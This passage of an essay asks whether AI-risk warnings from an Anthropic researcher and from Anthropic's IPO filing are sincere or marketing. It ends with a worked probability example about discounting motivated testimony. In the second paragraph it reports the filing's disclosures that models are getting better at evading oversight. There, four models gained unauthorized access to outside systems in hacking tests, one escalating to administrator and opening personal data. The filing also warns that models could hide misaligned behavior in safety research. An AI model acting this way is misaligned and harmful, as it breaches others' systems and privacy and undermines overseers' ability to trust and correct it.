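Anthropic had already warned investors about catastrophe in its filing, which it published on 26 October, about three weeks before the interview. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Axios counted about 70,000 words in the section, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

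Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models are getting better at avoiding oversight, and that AI agents may work too fast for people to review what they do. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks.

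Some of the filing's other warnings are close to Lin's own work. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), the filing warns that models used in research and safety tests could hide misaligned behavior. This is one of the main problems in automated alignment research, Lin's former field. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists extinction alongside the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, which suggests how varied the warnings are.

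Such warnings appear because securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could seriously harm the investment, and buyers can sue if the filing is misleading or leaves out something important. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that this legal liability makes the filing different from Anthropic's earlier talk of danger, which for years did the company little harm and set it apart from its competitors.

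But liability doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers believe every warning. Investors rarely sue because a company listed too many risks, so lawyers tend to include even unlikely ones. The filing is good evidence that the company couldn't safely leave these risks out, but weaker evidence of how likely anyone there thinks they are.

Readers also disagreed about its tone. Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" and still found the document full of euphemisms and understatement. These views are compatible, because a warning can be extreme by Wall Street's standards and still seem mild to someone who expects a catastrophe. If Mowshowitz is right,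 though, the people most directly responsible for selling the shares chose to make AI sound less frightening, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were using fear to sell shares.

The filing does contain a gentler pitch based on danger. Ortutay reports that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks, and the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. An investor can conclude that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is therefore the right company to own. Lin made the first claim but, in the published accounts, never the second, and his advice to slow down applied to his own employer too.

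### Warnings from people without shares

Shares in AI companies don't seem to explain the warnings, since many people who own none are not much less worried. In July the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the nonprofit wanted slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Häggström, an academic mathematician, thinks even a large slowdown would not be enough. Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares, gave a starker warning than Lin.

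These people can have other interests. A nonprofit that studies AI risk raises money from donors who fear it, and anyone who has warned about AI for years would like to have been right. But they don't profit when Anthropic's shares rise, and some would be glad to see the company shrink.

Their agreement with Lin is still weaker support than a list of names suggests, because researchers in this field read the same papers and often know one another. Ten of them repeating a forecast may amount to two or three independent judgments. Their agreement does show that people who aren't paid in Anthropic stock can hold Lin's views.

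### The charge against the industry

A broader version of the charge concerns companies and doesn't depend on Lin's shares or the date of the interview. Wilkins quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in April that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch" and that the strategy had worked brilliantly. Richard Seymour made the point in the title of his September essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, "AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch". Both pieces came out before Lin's interview, so neither is evidence about him.

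This version is stronger because it can be true even if every speaker is honest. The State of AI points out that Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety. A company can attract frightened researchers, let them talk without telling them what to say, and gain both their work and a reputation for candor.

The AI researcher Finbarr Timbers has argued that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. If he is right, this answers Wilkins's suggestion that Lin was exaggerating the danger for money, but not the claim that the company profits from such warnings. A company can profit from warnings it believes, so people can reasonably want an independent assessment without accusing it of lying.

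Such warnings may also be losing their value to Anthropic as advertising, because critics now treat them as confessions. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Former allies now quote Anthropic's warnings back at it and ask why it keeps building the technology it warns about. Versano did much the same with Lin.

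### Motive and truth

None of this settles whether Lin is right. A motive is a reason to rely less on what someone says, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Even if Lin spoke only to raise the price of his shares, AI could still match the best experts by the end of 2027. He could also be wrong by decades without ever intending to sell a share.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is as dangerous as Lin believes, and that an honest researcher would give such a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate to about 43%. If there is a 50% chance that the researcher is only marketing and would give the warning either way, the estimate should rise to just 25%. Even if the reader were certain it was marketing, the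 estimate should stay at 20%, because the researcher would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real.

Werdmuller is confident that AI won't be able to defeat anyone "any time soon", and that people are safe from a superintelligence that hasn't appeared. Lin's possible motive doesn't support either claim, and the fact that something hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about the next thirteen months. Werdmuller's points about poetry and human worth don't help predict the date either, since AI could take over most paid work without writing a good poem.

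Readers have most reason to be suspicious of the parts of the interview they must take on trust. Lin's date for superhuman AI and his estimates of the risk are personal judgments, and someone who suspects him of marketing can reasonably ignore them and look at other forecasts. But outsiders can use the companies' release dates and delays to check his argument that competition leaves too little time for testing, and the merits of his proposal to cut research to a quarter don't depend on his owning shares.
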